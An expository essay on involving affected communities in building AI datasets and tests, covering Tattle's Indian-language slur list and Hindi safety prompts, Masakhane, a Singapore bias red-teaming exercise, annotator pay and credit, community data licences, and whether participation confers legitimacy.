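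Tattle's work on Uli, a browser plugin that blurs abusive words, led to a dataset of more than 650 abusive terms in Hindi, Tamil, Malayalam and Indian English. *The Uli Dataset* (Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier collection made for the same purpose. For the newer list, eight to ten contributors from four feminist media organisations met online for an hour each week in April 2024 and added terms to a shared spreadsheet. They recorded how severe each term was, whether people used it casually, what made it harmful and which categories it belonged to, such as gender, caste or religion.

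The contributors pointed out that some sexual slurs against women also demean sex work as an occupation, which led to a new category, "profession". The words were already on the list, but the category lets developers find the ones that insult sex workers without searching through every slur against women.

### Two thousand Hindi test prompts

Tattle's other dataset tests whether language models respond safely to requests in Hindi. MLCommons, an engineering consortium that was building a safety benchmark, commissioned about 2,000 prompts on two kinds of hazard. According to Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, 23 contributors wrote and discussed prompts in six 90-minute online workshops, but Tattle Civic Tech's *AI Safety Benchmark Datasets in Hindi* (2024) reports 24 experts and workshops of 60 to 90 minutes.

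The contributors included social workers, journalists, fact-checkers and psychologists, and many belonged to or worked closely with marginalised communities. Most had worked with Tattle before, which probably made them quicker to trust the organisers but also more likely to share their concerns.

Tattle chose hate as one hazard before the workshops began, and the contributors voted on the other, picking sex-related crimes from five options. The contributors had not chosen online safety as the problem to work on, and for some it was not a priority. Tattle's research lead said that journalists who had faced physical violence had bigger worries than online abuse, and that one contributor had asked why anyone was trying to solve that problem.

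The contributors changed what the dataset treated as dangerous. Under MLCommons' rules, an answer that merely gives facts about a crime is safe, so a model that named a rape victim could pass. The contributors objected that some facts are illegal to reveal in India, such as the identity of a victim of a sex-related crime or the sex of a foetus. Many people had already gone online to try to identify the victims of notorious rapes. Tattle therefore added prompts asking for such facts.

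The contributors also wanted to define the hazard in terms of violence and power rather than legal definitions. Indian law does not treat marital rape as an offence, and it defines rape as something a man does to a woman. But Tattle's team had already found these gaps in its own reading, and had told contributors to include any act they believed should be a crime. Some of the improvement in the definition therefore came from research that a team could have done without workshops.

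Discussion brought out knowledge that prompt-writing alone had not. Contributors described little-known forms of caste-based sexual violence only after talking at length about related crimes. Discussion also allowed contributors who disliked working in shared documents to take part, while others turned their ideas into prompts.

The table shows how the team arrived at 2,014 prompts.

| How the prompt was made | Hate | Sex-related crimes |
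|---|---|---|
| A contributor wrote it | 359 | 493 |
| The team based it on a stereotype that a contributor described | 223 | – |
| The team filled in a template | 419 | 274 |
| The team wrote it | – | 96 |
| The team varied the punctuation or symbols | – | 50 |
| A language model wrote the prompt or its template | – | 100 |

Contributors wrote 852 of the prompts (42%) themselves. Templates produce many prompts from one idea by swapping in different slurs or crimes, so the dataset covers far fewer distinct harms than its size suggests. The contributors also had no time to review one another's prompts.

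Some of what they knew did not fit the dataset. Several noticed that models recommended services in other countries when a user mentioned self-harm or domestic violence. This is the same problem as the Brazilian emergency number in the Japanese health test. MLCommons' framework checks for unsafe answers, and it does not classify a referral to a useless helpline as unsafe.

### What a translation would have missed

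MLCommons also showed Tattle Civic Tech a sample of Hindi prompts from another supplier. Tattle judged that the prompts about hate came from American English, because several concerned prejudice against Black or Jewish people, who are not the main targets of hate in India. Their Hindi was also too formal. The prompts about sex-related crimes were more relevant, but they left out many Indian practices, settings and family relationships.

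Translating a prompt doesn't change its target. One contributor described a false rape accusation spread online about B. R. Ambedkar, who led the drafting of India's constitution and is a hero to Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste hierarchy. A set of American prompts would have nothing equivalent to translate. *Akal Badi ya Bias* (2024), a study of gender bias in Hindi, similarly found much of the existing material too Anglo-centric to be useful in India.

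This comparison is informal, since Tattle was judging another supplier's work and gave no counts. The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of participation from that of local authorship. Hindi speakers in India who were paid to write prompts alone at home would probably have written about caste and religion too.

### Masakhane and African translation

Masakhane gave its participants a larger role. It is an online community of researchers and language speakers that began at an African machine learning event in 2019. According to its founding paper, *Masakhane* (2020), the community aimed to build an African research community, create data and tools, and learn how to run research across a continent.

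Anyone could join the project, even without a degree or experience. International researchers mentored newcomers, who could train translation models by following tutorials on a free computing service. Someone who joined to translate school materials might end up building a system to translate them. Members voted on meeting agendas, and 33 participants chose which languages to work on. Within a year, the project had more than 400 participants from at least 20 countries and had published 46 benchmarks, most of them for translation from English into African languages.

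Participants also chose new sources of text. Much of the existing translated material came from missionary publications, which cover a narrow range of subjects. A group of Nigerians began translating their own writing into Yoruba and Igbo, including personal religious stories and undergraduate theses. A Namibian participant held sessions with Damara speakers to collect phrases about traditional clothing, songs and prayers.

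Eleven volunteers corrected machine translations in their own languages and found a danger that automatic scores did not show. They tested most of the models on a survey about COVID-19. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure how closely a translation matches a reference text, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Language | Score on missionary text | Score on the COVID-19 survey |
|---|---|---|
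| Nigerian Pidgin | 23.3 | 3.0 |
| Igbo | 34.9 | 11.9 |
| Fon | 31.1 | 15.4 |
| Shona | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Yoruba | 38.6 | 85.9 |

The reference text for the survey was the volunteer's corrected version of the model's translation, which should favour the model because a volunteer tends to keep wording that works. The scores for Pidgin and Igbo still fell sharply, so someone who relied on the earlier scores might have sent out a health survey that people could not understand.

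Yoruba's high score may mean that the translations were good, or that the volunteer corrected them lightly. Only Hausa had two volunteers, and their corrections agreed moderately (a correlation of 0.56). Igbo has many dialects, and Nekoto and colleagues think the Igbo model mixed them while the volunteer had to settle on one.

Any competent translator could have found these faults. The community contributed by finding people who could check languages that commercial platforms barely cover, and by connecting them with the people building the models. Nekoto and colleagues judged the approach by the number and variety of its participants, languages and publications. They didn't count harms or compare the approach with a conventional project.

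Other work grew out of the community. More than ten participants published papers on the problems of particular languages, and *Lanfrica* (2020) describes a public catalogue of research on African languages, built with the community's help because existing results were hard to find. Shamsuddeen Hassan Muhammad, who co-wrote the 2020 translation study, later led AfriHate.

### Nine Asian countries test for stereotypes

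Participation can also shape how people test a finished model. In late 2024, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit, ran a red-teaming exercise, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a system misbehave. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes 54 participants who already lived in Singapore or travelled there from China, India, Indonesia, Japan, Malaysia, South Korea, Thailand and Vietnam.

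IMDA describes them as experts in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies. Japan's six came from universities and AI organisations, according to the University of Tokyo (2024). They therefore contributed mostly local expertise, though some may also have belonged to groups that the stereotypes target.

Before the event, participants attended online workshops to discuss which biases mattered in their countries. The organisers offered nine categories based loosely on BBQ, a test of social bias designed for the United States. Participants gave examples of each and voted for their country's top three. Indian participants added caste, South Korean participants added physical appearance, and Vietnamese participants described a bias against young people, rather than the more usual concern about bias against older people.

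The organisers used these votes to set five challenges: gender, geography or national identity, race or religion, socio-economic status, and biases "unique" to a country. This was consultation, because participants advised but the organisers made the final choice.

Voting also narrowed the test. Neither sexual orientation nor disability reached the top three in any country, and neither became a main challenge, although Indonesian participants had described strong prejudice against gay people. Participants could still raise these biases in an open category. But a stereotype that harms a small group is likely to lose a vote when most voters are outside that group.

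At the event, participants acted as ordinary users and tried to draw biased answers from four models, including versions of Claude and Llama, without knowing which was which. They flagged answers they considered biased, and annotators accepted or rejected each one. Participants earned three points for a success with a single prompt and one point for a success that took three. Another 308 people took part online the following month.

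| Part of the exercise | Answers flagged | Accepted as biased | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| In person, English | 829 | 408 | 49.2% |
| In person, regional languages | 1,380 | 927 | 67.2% |
| Online, all languages | 3,104 | 1,887 | 60.8% |

At the in-person event, 86.1% of the successes took only one prompt. Biased answers were therefore easy to obtain, but the figure does not measure how often ordinary users would encounter them, because IMDA counted only the answers that participants flagged.

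IMDA takes the higher figure for regional languages as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but warns that participants' language skills affected the result. The gap may also partly reflect stricter judging in English, since IMDA's staff judged the English answers, while an annotator from each country judged those in its regional language.

Some prompts also forced a biased answer. One participant made a model pick the prettiest of three people from different parts of South Korea, and it picked the one from Seoul. IMDA suspects that models may just choose the first option in such cases, and Seoul was listed first. Reversing the order would have tested this.

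A better example is a request for a dialogue between three Singaporean prisoners, one convicted of gambling, one of drunkenness and one of drug use. The model gave the drunk man an Indian name, matching a stereotype that participants had described in the workshops. But a model that assigned the three men a Chinese, an Indian and a Malay name at random would do this a third of the time. To show bias, someone would need to run the prompt many times and count how often the drunk man gets an Indian name.

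### How many of the harms were new

The Singapore exercise allows a rough count of the categories that participants contributed, because BBQ's list predates the consultation. BBQ already covered physical appearance, which South Korea's participants had to add only because the organisers had left it out. It also covered age, though Vietnam's participants reversed the usual direction of the bias. BBQ lacked geography, but the organisers had included it before the participants voted. Caste was the only entirely new category that participants added to the main challenges, and a developer could have found it in an encyclopedia.

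Most of the new knowledge came from the participants' examples. South Korean participants described a belief that women misuse menstrual leave to run errands, and Chinese participants described one that men from Sichuan are afraid of their wives. A developer could know that gender and regional bias exist in both countries without thinking to test for either stereotype.

*Going PLACES* (Rastogi, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using image generators, which also respond to written prompts. University students in Ghana, Nigeria and two regions of India attended workshops on AI safety, discussed local symbols that a model might get wrong, and then submitted more than 26,000 examples of harmful images. The researchers compared the students' prompts with those from an earlier online contest that used the same interface and drew more than half of its participants from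 North America.

Only 83 of about 20,500 prompts also appeared in the earlier contest. This small overlap is not strong evidence of new knowledge, because people can word a request in so many ways that even two groups from the same town might produce few identical prompts. More of the contest's prompts referred to a particular culture (74%, compared with 58% of the students' prompts). The students' references were more varied, with more about food, places, rituals and social life, while the contest's were more often about art.

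Students reported failures that a standard list of harms would probably miss. In Ghana, one model drew Ga fishermen working on a Tuesday, which breaks a local taboo, and a prompt about an Ewe surgeon produced an image of a white man operating on a sheep. Nigerian participants objected to an image of a cat's eye because of its association with witchcraft. The fishing taboo and the cat's eye association are new to most safety teams, but it isn't obvious that a model should refuse to draw such images, and Rastogi and colleagues leave that decision open.

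It is hard to say how common such failures were. Students could write their own explanation when none of the listed options fitted, and did so for 15.3% of submissions, but the rate was 21.5% in Punjab and only 0.3% in Nigeria. Nigerian students had plenty to report that was specific to their region, so the difference may reflect how each university ran the work.

The comparison also has the same weakness as Tattle's. The students differed from the contest's participants in where they lived, how they were paid and what training they received. A group of Ghanaian students who received the same pay but attended no workshops would have shown what participation added beyond hiring people in Ghana.

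### Whether the harms appeared later and developers acted

A harm can be new to a list without ever happening, so a good test would check whether people later encountered it. Some of Tattle's examples had already happened online, where people had spread the accusation about Ambedkar and searched for the names of rape victims. But these were harms that people did to one another, and neither account of the project reports how often a language model helped with them. In Singapore and in the image study, models did produce the answers, but for testers who were trying to obtain them. None of these projects followed ordinary users afterwards to see which of the predicted harms they encountered.

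There is some evidence that developers use the results. Uli uses Tattle's slur list to hide the listed words for people who install it. The Mozilla Foundation's *Expanded Indian Language Data Set Mitigates Hate Speech Online in India, Elsewhere* reports that trust and safety teams use Tattle's datasets to detect harmful content in Indian languages, but does not name the teams or describe the effect on users.

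In Singapore, the developers of the tested models took part as partners, and IMDA advised developers to test in more languages and check that their data was representative. Its report came out two months after the exercise ended, too early to show whether they had followed this advice. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) describes the next event, in which more than 80 participants from 14 countries tested whether applications leaked data, not whether models had become less biased.

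A more convincing study would compare three lists of expected harms. Developers would write the first before consulting anyone, affected people would then write the second, and a separate group of local speakers, with no workshops or say in the design, would write the third. Reviewers who did not know who had written each list could count the harms that appeared on only one, then compare all three with a year of users' complaints. Tattle could have run a smaller test immediately, since it had another supplier's Hindi prompts on the same subjects. It could have sent those prompts and its own contributors' prompts to the same models to see which harmful answers only the contributors' prompts uncovered.

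## Pay, credit and control over the data

People who help make a dataset give their time and knowledge, and sometimes recordings of their voices, but others may gain far more from it than they do. Tattle's contributors described caste violence and sexual abuse so that developers could test language models, and those developers can keep earning money from the models long after the workshops end.

Unpaid work is not always exploitation. Masakhane's volunteers chose their own languages, learned to train translation models and in some cases published papers about them. A student who labels thousands of posts for nothing because an organiser has hinted at a job that doesn't exist also agrees to work without pay, but the organiser has misled the student and keeps nearly all the benefit. Organisers can also exploit people without lying, by taking advantage of their lack of better offers.

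Fair pay doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. A company could pay Hausa speakers well for a day of recording, then sell a voice service they can't afford. Whether this wrongs the speakers depends partly on what they agreed to and who controls the recordings afterwards.

### What contributors report

*Building Better* (Ousidhoum, Beloucif and Mohammad, 2024) surveyed 81 people, mostly researchers, who work on technology for languages with little data. Between them, they worked on more than 70 languages. More than 67% said they had at least once not received proper credit for their work. "Credit" covered both money and recognition, so this figure combines people who annotated without pay with people whose names were missing from a paper.

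Serious complaints include organisers offering company merchandise for months of work, or telling junior researchers that joining an online community was prestigious and would look good on a CV. Other organisers argued that helping speakers of the language should be reward enough. People who care about their language find that argument hard to resist, and 60% of respondents gave building technology for their own languages as a motive.

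Of the respondents who had spent from a day to more than a month annotating, 40% reported bad experiences. That may be only about ten people, since 27 respondents, a third of the total, said they had worked on annotation.

The survey probably overstates how common such treatment is. Ousidhoum and colleagues, who acknowledge the risk of selection bias, recruited through social media, online groups and direct emails, and people with a complaint had more reason to reply. But people who had left the field after a bad experience were unlikely to see the invitation, and the survey also reached few ordinary crowd workers. Its results are good evidence that both small groups and large technology companies have treated contributors badly, but not good evidence of how often they do so.

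Respondents had often joined these projects through communities or personal contacts because commercial platforms had too few speakers. Ousidhoum and colleagues point out that these ties build trust but also make it easier to take advantage of people. For example, a volunteer may find it awkward to ask a friend for a contract.

The shortage of annotators also harms the labels. Some researchers who could not find speakers of a particular variety recruited people from the wider region instead. Many Arabic projects have treated all of North Africa as if it had one dialect, sometimes to make their data look more plentiful than it was. Annotators paid per post have little reason to object, because they would lose income by admitting that they don't know the dialect.

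Ousidhoum and colleagues recommend paying annotators properly, for example under legally binding contracts, and including evidence of this in the published paper. They also want teams to agree on authorship before the work starts and to include as an author anyone who helps curate the data, design the annotation or write the paper. Organisers should tell annotators that they can become authors, for instance by analysing a model's errors in their language, choosing representative examples or explaining what made the annotation difficult.

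The authorship rules suit junior researchers best, because a publication can help a doctoral student get a job but is much less useful to a nurse or a farmer. For most annotators, authorship can therefore add to pay but not replace it.

### What counts as fair pay

Tattle tried to pay its contributors as experts but found no accepted standard for doing so. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues, who followed the organisation for eight months and interviewed 12 contributors and staff, explain that campaigns about data work focus on securing a minimum or living wage and offer little guidance to an organisation that wants to pay more.

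For the Hindi test prompts, Tattle paid everyone 1,200 rupees (about $13.50) an hour, roughly ten times the usual rate for data work in India. Fewer people took part than it had budgeted for, so it later shared the remaining money among them, which raised the rate to about 1,820 rupees an hour.

Most of the contributors interviewed were satisfied, and many cared more about the project's aims than about the fee. One, an assistant professor, compared the money to a gift but recognised that someone less secure might see it differently. A writer and policy consultant who had contributed to an earlier project turned this one down because the pay was too low. Interviews with people who accepted a rate tend to make it look fairer than it is.

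Even when everyone is paid the same rate, taking part costs some people more than others. A salaried professor can attend a workshop without losing income, while a freelance journalist may have to give up other paid work.

Whether annotators are paid by the item or by time also matters. In an earlier project, Tattle paid them per tweet, for about 8,000 tweets, so that they could work at their own speed. For the Hindi prompts it paid by time, so discussion was paid too. Under a rate per prompt, someone who described a little-known form of caste violence would have earned nothing if another person wrote the prompt.

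The fees were still modest. Even if all 23 contributors had attended all six workshops, Tattle would have paid them about 377,000 rupees ($4,200) in total, or about $2 for each of the 2,014 prompts. But MLCommons funded the work only as a pilot, and Tattle concluded that funders would consider its approach too expensive for larger datasets.

Competition makes it hard for any one organisation to pay more. The founder of another data work firm told the researchers that new companies quote very low rates to win contracts, so firms that pay fairly lose out. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues also cite 2025 ratings from Fairwork, which assesses working conditions, in which only 4 of 16 online work platforms paid at least the local minimum wage. An annotation project that pays the market rate may therefore pay unfairly.

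### The strain of labelling abuse

Experience of abuse can make people better judges of it, but it can also make the work more distressing. Many of Tattle's contributors belonged to or worked closely with the groups targeted by the slurs and stereotypes. The local experts in Chicago may also have worried that someone they knew could die if they missed a threat.

Tattle limited how much abusive material contributors saw by letting them open the documents only during weekly workshops of no more than 90 minutes. They worked in groups so that nobody had to face the material alone. For the Hindi prompts, a mental health service also offered every contributor counselling from people trained to deal with trauma. These precautions are sensible, but the study did not measure distress, so it can't show how well they worked.

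Such limits are harder to keep when there is a lot to label. At 100 tweets an hour, an annotator would need 45 of these weekly sessions to label the 6,644 tweets in AfriHate's Hausa set. AfriHate also raised the share of hateful tweets, which gives annotators more abuse to read.

A project could spread the work among more people, but it may struggle to find them if the language has few speakers. It could also let annotators skip a post or take a break without losing money. Payment per post discourages annotators from protecting themselves in these ways because they earn less when they do.

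### Who decides what happens after release

Tattle also had to decide what to do with its datasets. Social media companies could use the slur list to detect abuse, but they had long neglected users of Indian languages. Tattle considered whether to give the companies the list for free or charge for it, and whether any income should go to contributors as royalties. It also had to consider who would keep the list up to date, and whether contributors could refuse particular uses of their work.

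Most contributors left these decisions to Tattle, which they thought knew more about such things. They leaned towards letting the platforms have the data. One acknowledged that free access was unfair, but thought it worthwhile if it helped women, queer people and trans people even slightly. Only one contributor questioned the licensing terms and argued for more control.

Affected people may therefore want a dataset to exist without wanting to manage it. Tattle's contributors already had demanding jobs, and different people joined each project, so there was no stable group to make decisions. They left decisions to Tattle, but that doesn't show they would accept every future use. Tattle could handle routine requests itself and consult the contributors when a company proposed a new kind of use.

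Control over data begins with consent to particular uses. Someone who lets a radio station archive an interview has not agreed to let a company imitate their voice. People may also want to withdraw their data later, which is fairly easy while one organisation holds the only copy. It is harder after a public release, because other people have copies. Deleting a recording also does not remove what a model has already learned from it.

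Under community custody, an organisation holds data on a community's behalf and decides who may use it. The argument for this is that some knowledge doesn't belong to any one person. In The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*, an article on Māori views of AI, an interviewee named Shedlock describes individual ownership of data as a Pākehā (European New Zealander) idea. Many people hold the information about a family or tribe, so no single member can properly sign it away. But a custodian can also refuse a use that an individual speaker would have welcomed.

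### Three licences compared

Custodians and dataset owners often set their terms in a licence, which permits uses they could otherwise prevent. Standard open licences give everyone the same permission. Under CC0, for example, owners give up all the rights they can, and under CC BY they mainly ask for credit.

Okorie and Omino (2025), in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets*, argue that equal licence terms produce unequal results, because large companies have the computers and staff to profit from data first. They illustrate this with a story that draws on years of conversations with people in the field but is not a documented case. In the story, African researchers build a dataset in 20 languages, their funder releases it under CC0, and a large technology company turns it into a translation tool that the researchers' own communities can't afford.

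In *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context*, Creative Commons, which publishes these licences, reports similar concerns from people who took part in its discussions.

Three newer licences treat users differently. Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in New Zealand, uses a "kaitiakitanga" (guardianship) licence for its language tools. Okorie, Omino and their colleagues developed the Nwulite Obodo Open Data License for African datasets in 2024. Lelapa AI, an African research lab, and its partners created the Esethu licence for recordings of isiXhosa, a South African language.

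| | Kaitiakitanga | Nwulite Obodo | Esethu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can use it on standard terms | Nobody, since Te Hiku grants access | Users in developing countries | Anyone, for non-commercial purposes |
| What other users must do | Have aims that fit Māori customs and values | Provide an agreed benefit before using the data | Obtain a commercial licence, which is free for African companies |
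| Rules on new versions | No building Māori datasets or models with Te Hiku's Kaituhi tool | Same licence or a compatible one | Same licence |
| Where payments go | Not specified | To the dataset's provider, as money or in another form | Into making more data in isiXhosa or another African language |

#### Te Hiku's guardianship

Te Hiku has about 1,000 hours of recorded Māori speech. The Spinoff reports that Te Hiku builds its models only from material people have fully agreed to contribute. Kukutai (2024) notes that New Zealand law recognises the language as a treasure belonging to the Māori people, which helps explain why Te Hiku acts as a guardian rather than an ordinary owner.

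Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* covers tools that other developers can build into their own software. It keeps Te Hiku as the tools' guardian and bans uses such as discrimination and surveillance. Te Hiku also forbids people to use its Kaituhi tool to build Māori datasets or language models. Without that rule, a company could use Kaituhi's output to train a competitor.

At Te Hiku Media, users' control over their data depends on the product. Developers who send data through Papa Reo remain its guardians and decide whether Te Hiku may use it to improve the service. Under the terms for the pronunciation app Rongo, Te Hiku becomes the guardian of whatever people share and may use it to improve its models. The Spinoff reports that all contributors keep ownership of their data, but for Rongo users this evidently does not include approving each use.

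#### The Nwulite Obodo licence

The terms of this licence depend on where the user is. CIPIT, a law centre at Strathmore University in Kenya, helped to develop the licence and explains it in *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License*. Users outside developing countries must provide a benefit before they use the data. Each dataset's provider decides what the benefit will be, and it may be money, access to computers or a share in the work.

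Permission for users in developing countries is irrevocable as long as they keep to the terms, which makes it hard for a contributor to withdraw. If a user's country becomes too rich to qualify, the user has five years to adjust. Contributors can use a separate "split sheet" to agree on and record their shares of the work at the start. Tattle would need such a record if it decided to pay royalties.

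A developing country here is any country the World Bank does not class as high-income. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, points out that Chinese AI companies therefore have no extra obligations. Te Hiku would have to provide a benefit because New Zealand is a high-income country. A Kenyan student in London might have to as well, because CIPIT describes the favoured users as both citizens and residents of a developing country.

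Accounts of the rule on commercial use differ. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries can sell products made from the data only outside those countries. The apparent aim is to stop anyone from charging communities for their own language. But the rule could also keep local companies out of their home market. A Kenyan start-up, for example, could sell a voice assistant in London but not in Kisumu. Tarkowski, who analysed the legal text, found no general restriction on commercial use. Both accounts could be right if the restriction applies only to some users, but a start-up would need legal advice to know whether it is one of them.

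#### The Esethu licence

*The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) instead requires non-African companies to pay for commercial use, whether they are Chinese companies or start-ups in Bangladesh. A company counts as African if it has its headquarters in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but Africans hold the largest share. University researchers anywhere can use the recordings free for non-commercial work.

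The licence covers ten hours of speech from eight people, who received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. All the income must go into producing more data, so these speakers would benefit directly only if the project hired them again. The published terms leave decisions about commercial access to the organisations that hold the data and do not give the speakers a vote.

### Evidence that the licences work

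Te Hiku has the clearest record of using its control. Gazibara reports in *Big Tech threatens Maori language rights* that large technology companies tried to buy the rights to its language data and that it refused. One employee complained that the companies wanted "to sell our language back to us as a service". Te Hiku's approach has also influenced others. Taiuru, who writes about Māori data, proposes five more licences based on it, and both African licences share some of its ideas.

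Te Hiku probably gets more control from holding the recordings itself than from the wording of its licence, since companies have to ask for them. But it can't control every recording of the language, and a company that can't get its archive may still find Māori speech elsewhere online. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* (2022) links to its critique of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech recognition model, as another case of colonisation.

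The Nwulite Obodo licence has had little use. CIPIT's *NOODL* identifies its first use as a 2025 project at Maseno University on Dholuo, a Kenyan language with about five million speakers. People who had helped create the dataset chose the licence in workshops. A second dataset under the licence, Amara Hub's *DataTrust Africa* (2026), was released in January 2026, although Tarkowski described the Dholuo dataset as the only one that April. *DataTrust Africa* contains more than 350 clips from radio stations in northern Uganda, all in English so far, and Amara Hub plans to add local languages.

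Tarkowski calls the licence an experiment whose benefit-sharing terms need more work and examples. His report is broadly favourable. The Mozilla Foundation commissioned it and also supported the licence.

After training on the Esethu recordings, a speech recognition model got 31.0% of words wrong in a small isiXhosa test, down from 35.6%. But the recordings would have helped as much under any licence, and the claim that fees can pay for more data is based on a projection.

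Rajab and colleagues project that the dataset could grow from 10 hours to 893 in a year. They assume monthly income starts at 1% of the original dataset's cost and rises 20% each quarter. Over twelve months, that comes to about 16% of the original cost, enough for one or two more hours of speech at the same price per hour. Reaching 893 hours would take about 88 times the original budget, unless recording became far cheaper.

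None of the licences is easy to enforce once data is public, because someone would have to show that a company had trained a model on ten particular hours of speech. Okorie and Omino accept that owners may be unable to trace people who break the terms, and suggest that governments set and enforce a standard for AI developers.

### Do restrictions slow research?

The main objection is that barriers to using data do the most harm to languages that have little of it. Masakhane's members, for example, had been working with JW300, a collection of text in many languages from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website. *The NOODL license* reports that Masakhane abandoned the collection because the site's copyright notice ruled out text mining. African researchers could not use text in African languages because an American organisation owned the copyright. They had to start again and gather their own data.

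Restrictive licences can also prevent people from combining datasets. Suppose a researcher wants to publish the isiXhosa and Dholuo recordings as a single collection. The Esethu licence requires the collection to carry the Esethu terms, and the Nwulite Obodo licence requires either its own terms or compatible ones, so the researcher probably can't satisfy both. Licences meant to be open can conflict too. *Open but Incompatible* (van Gassen, 2026) examines these conflicts and includes a checklist for teams to use before they start annotating, when they can still choose different material.

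Getting permission also takes time. Te Hiku Media warns that its small team can't answer every request and gives priority to people who support Indigenous communities. A linguist who has a good project but doesn't support these communities might wait a long time.

Supporters of the new licences reply that some data would otherwise stay private. Rajab and colleagues describe a Namibian project that produced more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga with English translations. The team did not release the sentences because it could not find an African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made them. In that case, a restricted release would have given researchers more data than they had.

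They also argue that the extra effort has a purpose, because a company that must agree on a benefit has to find out who made the data and talk to them, which CC0 doesn't require. Researchers also don't always have a clear and simple system to give up. Gordon and Madekufamba, in *Copyright Compliance and Licensing Patterns in African NLP Datasets*, examined 249 projects and found that most datasets lacked clear licensing information. A careful researcher might prefer a restrictive licence to no stated terms.

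No study has compared how often people use similar datasets under open and restricted terms, so it is unknown how much restrictions affect use. The effect probably depends heavily on whom a licence restricts. The Esethu licence does little to hinder academic research, although researchers can disagree about what counts as non-commercial. The Nwulite Obodo licence requires every user in a rich country to provide a benefit, including universities that don't plan to sell anything. A university might meet this condition by working with the people who made the data, but only if those people have time.

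Fees are also more realistic for some datasets than others. Te Hiku can bargain because a thousand hours of Māori speech would be hard to replace. A company asked to pay for ten hours of isiXhosa speech may leave it out, and isiXhosa speakers would then lose any improvement the recordings might have brought.

Whether to charge for data also depends on its purpose. Tattle's slur list protects more people if more platforms use it, so charging for it could hurt the women it is supposed to help. The case for charging is stronger for voice recordings, which a company can turn into a product and sell back to the people who recorded them.

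## Legitimacy: does participation give people reason to accept a system?

A licence can give the people who made a dataset some control over its use. It does little for a Hausa speaker in Kano who never recorded or labelled any data and whose post a filter has just removed. The company that runs the filter may tell her that residents of her city helped build it. The question of legitimacy is whether their participation gives her a reason to accept the removal.

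### Acceptance and its grounds

The filter has normative legitimacy if people have good reason to accept its authority, and perceived legitimacy if they actually accept it. It can have either without the other. People sometimes accept authority without good reason, for example because a company misled them about who wrote the rules. They can also reject a fair system because they believe a false rumour about who controls it.

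Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, uses "legitimacy" to mean whether people see a system as legitimate, and argues that good performance does not guarantee acceptance. Social media companies gave far more people the means to speak and organise, but the public still questioned why a handful of firms should control what everyone sees.

In a study of how Germans judge public sector algorithms, König, Felfeli and colleagues (2022), in *The importance of effectiveness versus transparency and stakeholder involvement*, draw on a common division of legitimacy into three sources:

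- Input legitimacy comes from basing decisions on the views of the people affected, as when residents help write a filter's rules.
- Throughput legitimacy comes from an acceptable process, as when a company publishes its rules and lets independent experts check how it applies them.
- Output legitimacy comes from good results, as when the filter removes threats and leaves jokes alone.

Better labels contribute only to output legitimacy. If local annotators make a filter more accurate, people have more reason to accept it, but they would have the same reason if the company had reached that accuracy with a language model. Participation is a separate source of legitimacy only if it gives people a reason to accept the filter beyond its accuracy.

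### Two filters that remove the same posts

Suppose two social networks in Kano each use a filter for Hausa posts. A company abroad wrote the rules for one filter and hired outsiders to label the data. Kano residents wrote the rules for the other with its developers, labelled the data and elected a council that can change the rules. Both filters remove exactly the same posts. If a trader publishes the same post on both networks and both remove it, does she have more reason to accept the decision of the filter that residents helped make?

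Someone who cares only about results has to say that participation in itself gives people no reason to accept a system. On this view, participation is useful for getting better labels and foreseeing harms, and a company that could do both another way would owe the residents nothing more.

Although the rules suit residents on both networks, residents control only the Kano filter's rules, an advantage that doesn't show in its outputs. If a new insult spreads, or residents come to think that the filter removes too much, their council can change the rules, whereas users of the imported filter can only ask the company to do so.

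A critic could reply that this is still a difference in results, only later ones. That difference disappears if the foreign company will always make whatever change the council would have made. The company is then like a king who issues the same laws a parliament would have passed. Many people think the king's subjects still lack something, because they get the laws they want only as long as the king wants them too, while others think nothing is missing. The example can't settle this disagreement, partly because it is hard to imagine a king or a company staying so obliging. It is reasonable to doubt that a real company would, so even someone who cares only about results has a reason to want residents to control the rules.

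The trader may also want an explanation and a chance to appeal, which Abiri includes among the conditions that help people accept authority. A foreign company could offer an explanation and an appeal without involving any residents, so neither is an advantage of participation itself.

If the residents had only labelled posts, under rules that the developers wrote alone, their involvement would give the trader very little reason to accept the system. Similarly, local builders who put up a tax office don't give anyone else a reason to accept the tax.

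### An argument from participation

The case for saying that participation makes a system legitimate has three premises:

1. People subject to a system's power are entitled to a say in its rules.
2. Those who took part can speak for the others.
3. Taking part gave them real influence over the rules.

If all three are true, the trader has some reason to accept a decision she dislikes, much as a citizen has some reason to obey a law she voted against.

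The entitlement is strongest when a system has power over people who can't easily avoid it. A hate speech filter on a network restricts what people can say to one another there, and a trader whose customers all use that network can't easily leave. Software that marks place names in news articles has no such power, so its developers may need good annotators but not anyone's authorisation.

#### Who speaks for a community

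The Kano council has a claim to speak for residents because they elected it. Real projects rarely hold elections. The polarisation project required its community annotators to have degrees, and the reclaimed-slur study recruited through organisations for AI researchers. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, a review of participatory AI, point out that every invitation leaves some people out. Those left out are typically the worst off, such as people who read poorly, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. Calling a group a "community" can also hide differences in power among its members.

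A Kano resident can explain a coded threat whether or not she represents anyone, so a company is wrong to treat her help as the city's agreement.

#### Whether a few annotators can authorise anything

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) discusses people who rate a language model's answers so that developers can train it on their preferences. It distinguishes annotators who provide evidence from annotators who exercise authority. A label matters as evidence because of what the annotator says and whether it is right, so a mistaken label is poor evidence. If the annotator is exercising authority, the label matters because of who they are, and it still counts if they are mistaken, as a vote would.

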